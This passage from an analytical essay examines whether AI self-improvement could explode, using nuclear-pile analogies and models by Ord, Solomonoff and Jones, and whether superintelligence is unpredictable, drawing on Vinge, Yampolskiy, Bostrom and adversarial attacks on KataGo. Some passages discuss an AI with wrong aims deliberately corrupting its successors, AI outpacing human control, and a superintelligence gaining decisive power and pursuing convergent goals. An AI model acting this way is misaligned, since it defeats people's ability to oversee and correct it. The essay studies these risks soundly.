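|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

This threshold is much less sharp than the one in a pile. Every chain in a subcritical pile dies out, but at r = 0.8 software keeps improving, though at a falling percentage rate. Its efficiency eventually grows as the fourth power of time and never levels off. Just above the threshold, the acceleration is slow. At r = 1.2, efficiency starts doubling in less than a month only after 22 doublings, which together raise it about four-million-fold, and the software might well reach some limit before then.

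The starting pace can matter more than the exact value of r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is still 1.2, all ten doublings take a little over six months, which by most standards would be an explosion. The speed of the reaction in a pile likewise depends on the generation time as well as on k. In models of this kind, an r slightly below 1 and an r slightly above it give nearly the same history for a long time, so Yudkowsky's contrast between 0.9994 and 1.0006 overstates what happens at the threshold.

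### Why the generation time decides whether growth can reach infinity

At r = 1.2, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about nine years if the first takes one year. In the model, efficiency therefore goes to infinity at a definite date. The more dramatic graphs of an intelligence explosion come from this kind of singular growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what such growth would require.

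The usual models have the form

dA/dt = cA^p,

where A is some measure of AI capability and c and p are constants. Ord wrote the exponent as r, but it is a different quantity from the returns parameter. In the simple model above, p equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 1.2 gives a p of 1.17 and an r of 0.8 gives 0.75. Both pass 1 together. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

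Ord showed that this jump from exponential to singular growth depends on the form of the equation. If any positive function f(A) replaces cA^p, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the sum of these times, the integral of 1/f(A). Growth is singular if this integral is finite, as it is for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, so A keeps speeding up and outgrows any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

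In equations like these, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. But real AI systems first have to design, train and test a successor. Ord therefore modelled capability as rising in steps, where the generation time Tₙ is how long the nth cycle of self-improvement takes.

If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so their sum is finite. Singular growth is therefore impossible however large the improvements are, even if every trip multiplies A by a thousand or squares it.

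Singular growth is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough that T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total. The improvements then need not be large, as long as they add up to more than any fixed limit. Ord proved that these two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, so overshooting one cannot make up for missing the other.

Two of his examples show how strict this is. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, a huge gain. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is about 101 years, but the total gain grows without limit, so the growth is singular.

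The same point is easier to see in a model that Ord took from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …

adds up to four years, at which point the model has infinitely fast computers.

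If no doubling can take less than a month, because even very fast researchers have to wait for factories, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model, computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. This removes the singularity, but twelve more doublings in the fifth year raise speed another 4,096-fold, which would not be much easier to manage than a singularity.

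Ord considered it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. His result therefore counts against progress becoming infinite at a finite time, which few people who use singular models literally expect, but it gives little reassurance about speed. He pointed out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would compress a decade of progress into each year. Yudkowsky's claim that the loop could run much faster than human research is compatible with Ord's result. Supporting Yudkowsky's claim would require evidence about how far AI systems can shorten the slow steps, which the analogy with a nuclear pile doesn't provide.

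### Why nobody can take Fermi's reading

A subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from its source by 1/(1 − k), so Fermi's group could tell how far they were from critical by counting neutrons. They could do this without knowing k beforehand, as long as they knew the form of the law and could rely on it for layers they had not yet built.

People measuring AI progress have no such law. In Ord's analysis, whether growth is singular depends on the whole relation between capability and further progress, including at levels of capability not yet reached. Strong growth in one stretch can make up for weak growth in another, and strong growth can also fade. He concluded that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the form of that relation.

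He gave the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, capability rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This is faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity. In the usual models, growth that accelerates like this would have to reach infinity in a finite time.

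Ord's conclusion is about where a process is heading. If "explosion" only means that years of progress have happened within months, people could in principle observe one during or after it, but they could not tell from those observations whether the acceleration would continue. Ord wrote that returns above 1 over some range are limited evidence for an explosion. He suggested also watching how the returns change and how far developers can cut the generation time.

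Fermi's formula can be applied to AI, but the resulting figure would mean very little. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If AI accounted for all of this speedup, and we treat human research as the source and AI's contribution as the chain, then 1/(1 − k) = 1.9 and k is about 0.47, well below the critical value of 1. However, Fermi's foil lay in the pile overnight, long enough for the count to settle, whereas the systems that sped up research in 2026 had barely begun to affect the systems two generations later. Also, k stayed the same while Fermi's group took a reading, but research at Anthropic aims to produce better researchers, which could raise k.

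Another problem is that physicists can count neutrons, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate on the Elo scale, where progress has been roughly linear. An Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating may therefore depend on which of two reasonable scales is used.

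Whether growth is singular depends less on this choice. If A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is close to being such a measure. Ord compared it to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

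The generation time is the easiest part of the analogy to measure, because companies know how long their training runs take. Ord suggested that requiring the leading companies to report this time may be good policy. Otherwise, outsiders would depend on what the companies chose to publish.

### The diminishing-returns objection

Critics of the intelligence explosion have long argued that the loop would slow down. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, Robin Hanson said some people imagine an engineer that makes itself 1 percent smarter, then does so again a little sooner, and so on to infinity. He objected that this assumes the task stays equally hard, when an engineer that starts with the easiest improvements will find the remaining ones harder. Hanson added that IQ scores had risen for a century and computers had made engineers much more productive, but Moore's law, the steady doubling of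 the number of components on a chip, had not sped up because the engineers' work had also become harder.

The philosopher David Thorstad took up the objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that good ideas become harder to find. Chips are a standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

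These facts show that returns diminish. They don't show that a closed loop would slow down, and an economic model that Ord discussed makes clear why. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive and reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of A keeps falling, as Hanson and Thorstad would expect.

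Now let AI systems do the research, and let A be their efficiency. With a fixed amount of computing C, the available labour is CA, so it grows as the technology improves. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, harder problems multiply its percentage growth rate by 0.71, but the larger AI workforce multiplies it by 1.74. The resulting rate is 1.23 times as high, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find.

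Over the four decades that Bloom's group studied, chip density doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling required about 15 percent more researchers. In a world like Solomonoff's, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, increasing the supply of labour by far more than the 15 percent needed. This did not happen for Hanson's engineers, because a faster chip did not make twice as many engineers.

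However, the reply assumes that AI can do all of the research, although chip-making also needs factories and experiments. It shows only that diminishing returns and acceleration are compatible, and the values of λ and β still have to be estimated from evidence. Ord also noted that models of this type describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because A is only the efficiency of systems that already do research as well as people. A million copies of a competent researcher might finish every routine project quickly and still not have the idea that starts a new field. But such systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so Ord regarded the model as something of a lower bound.

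### Evidence on whether the loop sustains itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared past gains in software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind them, and concluded that r may well be above 1. If so, software progress could accelerate even without more chips.

This is about the best evidence available on r, but it is uncertain for several reasons. People did the research in those years with rapidly growing computing power, which may account for some of the gains. The efficiency of software is also hard to measure, and a modest error could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Ord made the general point that growth is very sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI are rough. Even if the estimate for the past is correct, r could fall as software approaches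 its limits, or rise if AI systems turn out to be better at finding new approaches.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

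Nearly all participants accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible. Field and colleagues count one exception in one passage and two in another. Many of those who accepted the possibility doubted that it would be explosive, and 16 transcripts contain technical reasons for scepticism. Eleven mention limits on computing power and five mention data. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having ideas or choosing among them, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate.

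One researcher at a leading company argued that once a model can judge its own answers well enough, human time will stop being a "binding constraint" on progress. This threshold is much like criticality, and in the analogy's terms, the reaction would no longer need its delayed neutrons. Another participant, also from a leading company, thought people wrongly imagine self-improvement as something that nobody is doing today and that somebody will one day get to work. This participant saw a much more gradual change, which fits the soft threshold in r better than the sharp one in a pile.

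The interviews show what some well-placed people believe but are a poor basis for estimating how common those beliefs are. The team invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, and people who find the subject worthwhile were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through personal networks and recommendations. The interviewers also gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion in which the process becomes "self-sustaining" past a certain point. That definition already includes a critical threshold, so the participants' willingness to talk in those terms is not independent evidence for one.

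Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics were more divided. To explain the difference, people at the companies said they had seen sceptical predictions fail first-hand, though some also mentioned that the companies attract believers. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, but they don't help much in estimating r. Over the following year, AI took over more research tasks, as expected, but there is not yet evidence of a loop that runs without people.

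### Aims, outcomes and a different jump

Nuclear weapons also come up in this discussion because they increased explosive power so much. According to Grace, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. People could easily take this jump as a precedent for a sudden leap in AI.

Grace argued that the jump in explosive power has little to do with critical mass. Older explosives also use chain reactions, but chemical ones. Power rose so steeply because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. AI has no obvious equivalent of this gap. She also considered whether the need for a critical mass had kept people from making weaker nuclear weapons first. But physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the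 first nuclear explosion. Even if they had improved nuclear weapons gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The history of explosives therefore does little to support the claim that one AI project would suddenly take off, and the physics of a single pile is little reason to expect AI as a technology to make a historic leap.

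The analogy is weakest on outcomes. A physicist who knows how much energy a pile will release can work out what it will do to its surroundings, but what an AI system will do depends on its aims as well as on how fast its abilities grow. A neutron has no aims, so it can't try to avoid a control rod or arrange for the next generation of neutrons to avoid one. Ord warned that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all of its successors, a danger with no counterpart in reactor physics. An AI system might also help to keep the process safe or decline to continue it, which neutrons cannot do either.

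Speed still affects the outcome, as it does in a reactor. If AI systems take over the slow steps in AI research, which correspond to the delayed neutrons, people will have less time to study one system before the next arrives. Ord expected the development of new abilities to speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between systems would also give people fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. In 17 of the 25 transcripts, Field and colleagues found a similar worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The harm from this lost time would depend on how often the systems need correcting, which can't be estimated from the chain reaction analogy.

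## The argument that a more capable mind cannot be predicted

The nuclear comparison is little help in predicting what a superintelligence would do. Some writers think nothing could help, because a superintelligence would be smarter than anyone who tried to predict it. The best-known version of this view is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, prepared the essay for a symposium on speculative ideas, and NASA published the proceedings as *Vision-21* (1993).

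### Vinge's wall

The view began with a problem in writing fiction, which is that authors apparently cannot give a character better ideas than their own. Early in his career, Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, quotes his account of trying to write a similar story. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

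By 1993 Vinge thought that everyone would run into this problem. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once it did, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the problem. They had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead.

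He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that a world with superhuman minds would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from other animals. The analogy makes a very large change plausible, but it doesn't show that people could know nothing about it.

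Vinge didn't treat the wall as completely opaque either, and he made guesses, possibly bad ones, about the world beyond it. He thought human extinction was possible. He expected machines of roughly human ability to do narrow jobs inside larger systems. He also expected superhuman minds to exchange far more information than speech can carry, and perhaps to copy and merge parts of themselves.

Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks as a person does but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, whose thinking is different in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Campbell's objection applies mainly to the strong kind. A novelist can spend a week on a deduction that a fictional detective makes in a second, so people could presumably follow a mind that was only faster, given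 enough time.

### What the argument proves

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky called Vinge's view the Event Horizon and divided it into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds would make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim, that the future would be "absolutely unpredictable", is the unpredictability thesis. The usual argument for the strong claim, which LessWrong also gives, has two premises:

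1. If a person could always predict what a superintelligence would do, that person could do as well as the superintelligence by doing whatever they predicted.
2. No person can do as well as a superintelligence.
3. Therefore, no person can always predict what a superintelligence would do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true more or less by definition. The first can only cover choices that the predictor is able to copy, such as moves in a board game, because predicting that a sprinter will run 100 metres in under ten seconds doesn't enable anyone else to do it. The prediction must also be exact, since knowing that a mathematician will find a valid proof is not the same as having the proof.

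A prediction must also come in time. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. A reader objected in a comment that people could predict every move by working through the program's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one position a second without rest would need over six years to reproduce one second of its search, and more than a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute move.

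For this reason, Arbital limits the principle to people without machine aid. It also limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can play it as well as any superintelligence, and can predict that a game between them will end in a draw.

With these limits the argument is sound, but it shows only that predictions must sometimes fail, while the strong claim requires that they always fail. Predictions could still be right nearly all the time. Suppose a forecaster predicted each of Deep Blue's moves with 99 percent accuracy. The chance of getting all forty moves of a game right would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about two in three. The forecaster could still be a weaker player than Deep Blue, since a single wrong move can lose a game.

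Yudkowsky also pointed out that strong claims about the singularity tend to contradict one another. The strong form of the intelligence explosion claim is that self-improvement will grow like a supercritical chain reaction and produce superintelligence well before it reaches physical limits. But if people can know nothing about what a superintelligence will do, they cannot know that it will keep improving itself. At most, they could consistently predict the explosion until superintelligence arrives.

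### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

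The weak step in the proof is the inference that someone who makes the same decisions as another mind is as smart as that mind. Someone with a reliable list of Deep Blue's moves would play as well as Deep Blue without understanding any of them. If the list came from a second computer running the same program, the person and the computer together would match Deep Blue without contradicting the definition. The proof must therefore be restricted to unaided people, as Arbital's principle is.

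Yampolskiy defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He added that statistical predictions can still be better than random guesses. On this definition, his result is very different from the strong claim, although both are called unpredictability.

He suggested measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. This measure distinguishes cleverness from noise. Nobody can predict the next frame of static on an old television, but viewers learn nothing from it, so its Bayesian surprise soon falls to almost zero. An odd move by a strong chess player, however, may completely change an observer's view of the game.

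Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, has less support. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would surprise nobody. A program less capable than its makers can still surprise them if it searches for solutions where they didn't think to look, as a passage he quotes from Arbital acknowledges.

He concluded that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still try to make AI safer. His proof doesn't establish that complete safety is impossible. The programmers of a chess engine can't predict its moves, but they can make sure it never plays an illegal one, because they can check a rule that covers every move without knowing which comes next. It is much less clear whether people could state and enforce such a rule for a superintelligence, but being unable to predict its individual actions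 doesn't show that no such rule exists.

### What Deep Blue's programmers could expect

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov. If they could have, they might have beaten him themselves. But they had designed it to look for moves that led towards winning positions, so they knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's exact actions while still being able to predict something about the results.

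Someone can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer would much rather play against RandomBlue.

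Suppose there are twenty legal moves at every turn and only one is good, but the observer has no idea which, and so gives each a probability of 5 percent. If Deep Blue always finds the good move, it plays a perfect game. RandomBlue finds it once in twenty turns on average, and would get through forty turns without a mistake about once in 10⁵² games. The observer knows that Deep Blue selects its moves for their results, but the forecasts of the moves leave this out.

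If Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move therefore probably has a strength that the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The expectation that Deep Blue would win was never certain, however. A comment under Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won their first match, in 1996, by 4–2. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by only 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. The Elo system gives a way to see how confidence in the result should depend on the difference in ability. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

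1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Deep Blue's score in 1997 corresponds to a rating difference of about 58 points, though six games are a very small sample. With a 400-point difference, the stronger player should score about 91 percent, and with 800 points, about 99 percent. So the result becomes easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict. If this pattern holds outside chess, then the further a superintelligence surpasses people, the more confident people can be that it will achieve its goals.

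But this kind of forecast seems more informative in chess than it would be elsewhere, because the rules define winning exactly and a game changes nothing outside the board. If a superintelligence set out to cure a disease, the corresponding forecast would be that the disease disappears, without any indication of what else the system would do along the way. Yampolskiy similarly observed that any desirable state of the world can be reached in countless ways, and argued that most of them are unsafe.

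A superintelligence might also use means that nobody has thought of. Chess players know every legal move, even if they can't tell which is best, but nobody has a complete list of what is possible in the world. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth. Soldiers defending a tenth-century castle might well have expected a twentieth-century army to capture it, but they wouldn't have known to prepare for aircraft.

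In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would face this uncertainty too, because each one would have to approve the design of a more capable successor without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

### A blind spot in Go

Even the prediction that the more capable player will win can turn out to be false. Top professional Go players normally cannot beat programs such as KataGo and Leela Zero, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to do it. Researchers found the method by training another program to search for weaknesses in KataGo. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to save it.

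A person can do this too. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper beat KataGo and Leela Zero while each was examining roughly 100,000 positions per move. Against KataGo, the expert had the inner group in place by move 36 and by move 95 had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

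The KataGo result is a problem for both sides of the argument about prediction. The expert couldn't match KataGo in ordinary play but could predict its choices well enough to build a trap around them. So a weaker player who knows about a specific flaw can sometimes predict a stronger one in detail. But anyone who relied on ratings would have wrongly expected KataGo to win. A rating uses a single number to describe a player's strength against everybody, and KataGo was weaker against opponents who could exploit its blind spot.

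KataGo could reasonably be described as superhuman only at the kinds of position that turn up in normal games, rather than at Go as a whole. But this weakens the forecast, because people could be confident that a system will win only if they knew it had no such gaps. They learned about KataGo's gap only because another program had searched for it.

The gap was also hard to close. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but researchers then retrained an attacking program that won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks as well. Another attacker still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

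These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably made KataGo harder to exploit. But the later attacks used rings with different shapes inside them, and the last one used a larger, more oblong ring. According to the paper, such differences hardly affect the best way to play, and humans handle them easily. So KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger of being surrounded.

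It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a superintelligence. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it can lose in the same way fifteen times in a row, whereas a more general mind might notice the pattern after two losses. A system that could redesign itself might also look for its own blind spots. But KataGo's record shows that a system can be very strong on average and still have a weakness that any competent human would see, and that training against known examples may not remove it.

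### Unpredictability that doesn't depend on intelligence

Some things are hard to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's intelligence. Chaos is the best-known example. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting point grow into large differences later. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a very simple equation,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9,

in which each value is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. From a starting value of 0.5, x jumps back and forth and never settles into a repeating pattern. If a forecaster measures the start with an error of 10⁻¹⁰, the forecast stays reasonably accurate for about 49 steps. A measurement that is a million times more accurate extends this only to 74 steps.

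The reason is that the error grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. If it starts at ε and grows as εe^(λt), it reaches some unacceptable size Δ after

T = ln(Δ/ε)/λ

steps. Dividing ε by ten always adds the same amount to T, here about four steps. Exponentially better measurement therefore gives only a linear gain in how far ahead anyone can see. The paper cites meteorologists who concluded that local weather forecasts can't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data they have. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

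Chaos mostly affects details. People can be sure that x will stay between −2 and 2, no matter how badly they measure its starting value. Similarly, no one can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next January, but anyone can safely predict that January will be colder than July. If the events following an intelligence explosion were chaotic, small accidents could determine which of several futures came about, as they can in ordinary politics, but people might still be able to say what those futures were.

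The paper instead uses chaos to argue that superintelligences would be only modestly better than people at predicting and planning. This argument underrates the value of correcting course. A driver doesn't need to forecast every gust of wind to stay in lane, because she can keep steering.

A second argument in the paper comes from an experiment with the chess engine Stockfish. In 100 positions, once the engine was examining about half a million possibilities, doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5 percent of the time. But the experiment judged moves by a longer search with the same engine, so it couldn't detect better moves that Stockfish systematically undervalues. The paper itself reports that AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match. It also acknowledges that a player who finds a better move 5 percent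 of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

In his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history, because it depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. For example, anyone who had predicted the jet engine in full working detail in 1900 would have invented it then. Vinge's argument has much the same structure, but it relies on a difference in ability rather than in time.

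Popper applied his argument to any predictor, including a calculating machine, so a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either. The argument still allows less detailed forecasts, such as Moore's law, which held for decades although nobody knew the later chip designs in advance. But if an intelligence explosion produced a century's worth of new knowledge in one year, predicting the end of that year could be as hard as predicting the world a century ahead is now.

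People can also apparently find the results of some programs only by running them, a property Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility. One of his examples is a row of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule he numbered 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern whose middle column looks random. Nobody has found a formula that gives the colour of that column at a distant step.

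Irreducibility isn't unique to superintelligence, since a row of cells with no intelligence can be irreducible. It also needn't prevent all prediction. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems follows simpler rules, so people can compute that behaviour without tracking every detail.

Engineers can also predict an irreducible program by running a copy on a faster computer. That works for a chess program, but a copy of a superintelligence would also be a superintelligence. Anyone who ran it to test its safety would already be taking some of the risk, and the superintelligence's behaviour in the world would depend on events that no test included. Whether a general procedure could check every possible program for dangerous behaviour is a separate question that bears more directly on control.

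The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that if a singularity is a point beyond which people cannot predict, then the stock market and most of the weather are going through one all the time. He was right that such unpredictability is ordinary. Share prices are unpredictable for a reason that resembles Vinge's. If traders could foresee tomorrow's rise, they would buy today, and the price would rise today instead.

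People know the usual range of temperatures for each month and roughly how much share prices vary in a normal year. They have no such record for superintelligence, and they disagree even about whether humans would still exist, so their uncertainty is much wider. Still, a lack of past cases doesn't make prediction impossible, since Fermi's group predicted the behavior of its chain reaction without any.

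## What could be predicted about a world after superintelligence

Bostrom objected in Hanson's 1998 debate that people who accept the unpredictability thesis have no reason to steer events towards a good outcome. That is a bad consequence of believing the thesis, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false. A doctor who tells a patient that no treatment will work may still be right.

The objection matters more for how people should act while they are unsure whether the thesis is true. Suppose an effort to steer events uses resources worth C and would bring an expected benefit of B if people can foresee its effects. If the thesis is true, nobody has more reason to expect good than harm from the effort, so only the resources used count. If the thesis has a probability p of being false, the effort is worthwhile when pB is greater than C. If p is 10 percent and B is 100 times C, for example,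 pB is ten times C. So even someone who thinks the thesis is likely true can have good reason to act as if it were false.

Vinge told the other participants that his intuition still favoured unknowability, but that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he wrote that nothing in his argument specified or restricted what the later world would be like. He then listed the routes to that world that he thought most likely.

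To refute the thesis, someone has to name a fact about the later world that people can know now. Bostrom thought there were several. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if there were many competing agents instead of one, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He proposed a more ambitious way to forecast the outcome, which he called the track hypothesis.

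### The track hypothesis

People will build the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence what those systems value. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could then make the world conform to its values. Bostrom argued that each set of values has a state of the world that satisfies it best, and that once events are on the "track" towards this state, they will continue until they reach it. Without following every step, a forecaster can therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and predict that the world will settle into one of the corresponding states.

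Bostrom accepted that the forecast might lack detail. Someone who knows that a superintelligence will maximise pleasure still doesn't know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what it would be like to live in the resulting world.

The hypothesis assumes that people know the system's values and that these stay fixed. Knowing them roughly may not be enough, because the more power a system has, the more a small difference in values can affect the result. A builder who values total human happiness and one who values average happiness would agree today about most policies, such as curing malaria. But given the power to rearrange a galaxy, the first would fill it with as many reasonably happy people as possible, while the second might prefer a small, blissful population.

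Builders may also fail to give a system the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom said this would take a serious mistake. He could imagine a superintelligence that turned all available matter into park benches, but not why anybody would build one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he was less optimistic, writing that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. If so, predictions based on the builders' values may miss the course the world actually takes. A system that starts with the right values must also keep them as it modifies itself.

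A second assumption is that the superintelligence has decisive power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes this idea to what it calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents hold that once AI systems do most AI research, any lead reinforces itself, and the leader can use that lead to build weapons that neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself.

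Some arithmetic supports the first part of this. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. While capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. After the leader's capability has doubled every month for half a year, the factor is 64. This calculation assumes the follower can't copy or steal the leader's work, and it doesn't show that a 64-fold lead in software would win a war. Sandberg noted in the 1998 debate that nuclear weapons had not made their first owner dominant, since the United States couldn't stop other countries from developing them.

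A superintelligence might not seek such power either. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another participant, said that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. This is less reassuring if a superintelligence would have a use for what humans need.

The track hypothesis also requires that a superintelligence have few rivals. If several superintelligences with different values hold comparable power, the outcome depends on how they bargain or fight, and may not fully satisfy any of them. Bostrom admitted in 2012 that nobody yet fully understood the strategic considerations for a superintelligence that may have powerful rivals.

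### Three grounds for prediction

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will aim at. He repeated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the book.

1. **Design.** If the builders can reliably give a system a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal.
2. **Inheritance.** If somebody makes a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy may keep the motives of the original, even after it becomes far more intelligent.
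3. **Convergent means.** Some things are useful for almost any goal, so people can expect a superintelligence to pursue them even if they don't know its final goal.

Predictions from design are the most informative kind if the builders are competent. They are the worst kind if people wrongly trust the builders, because forecasters will then be confident about the very thing the builders got wrong. Predictions from inheritance have a similar weakness, because copying or later improvements might corrupt the original's values, as Bostrom warned. Knowing the original may not be enough either, since many people have behaved decently while they had little power and badly once they had a lot.

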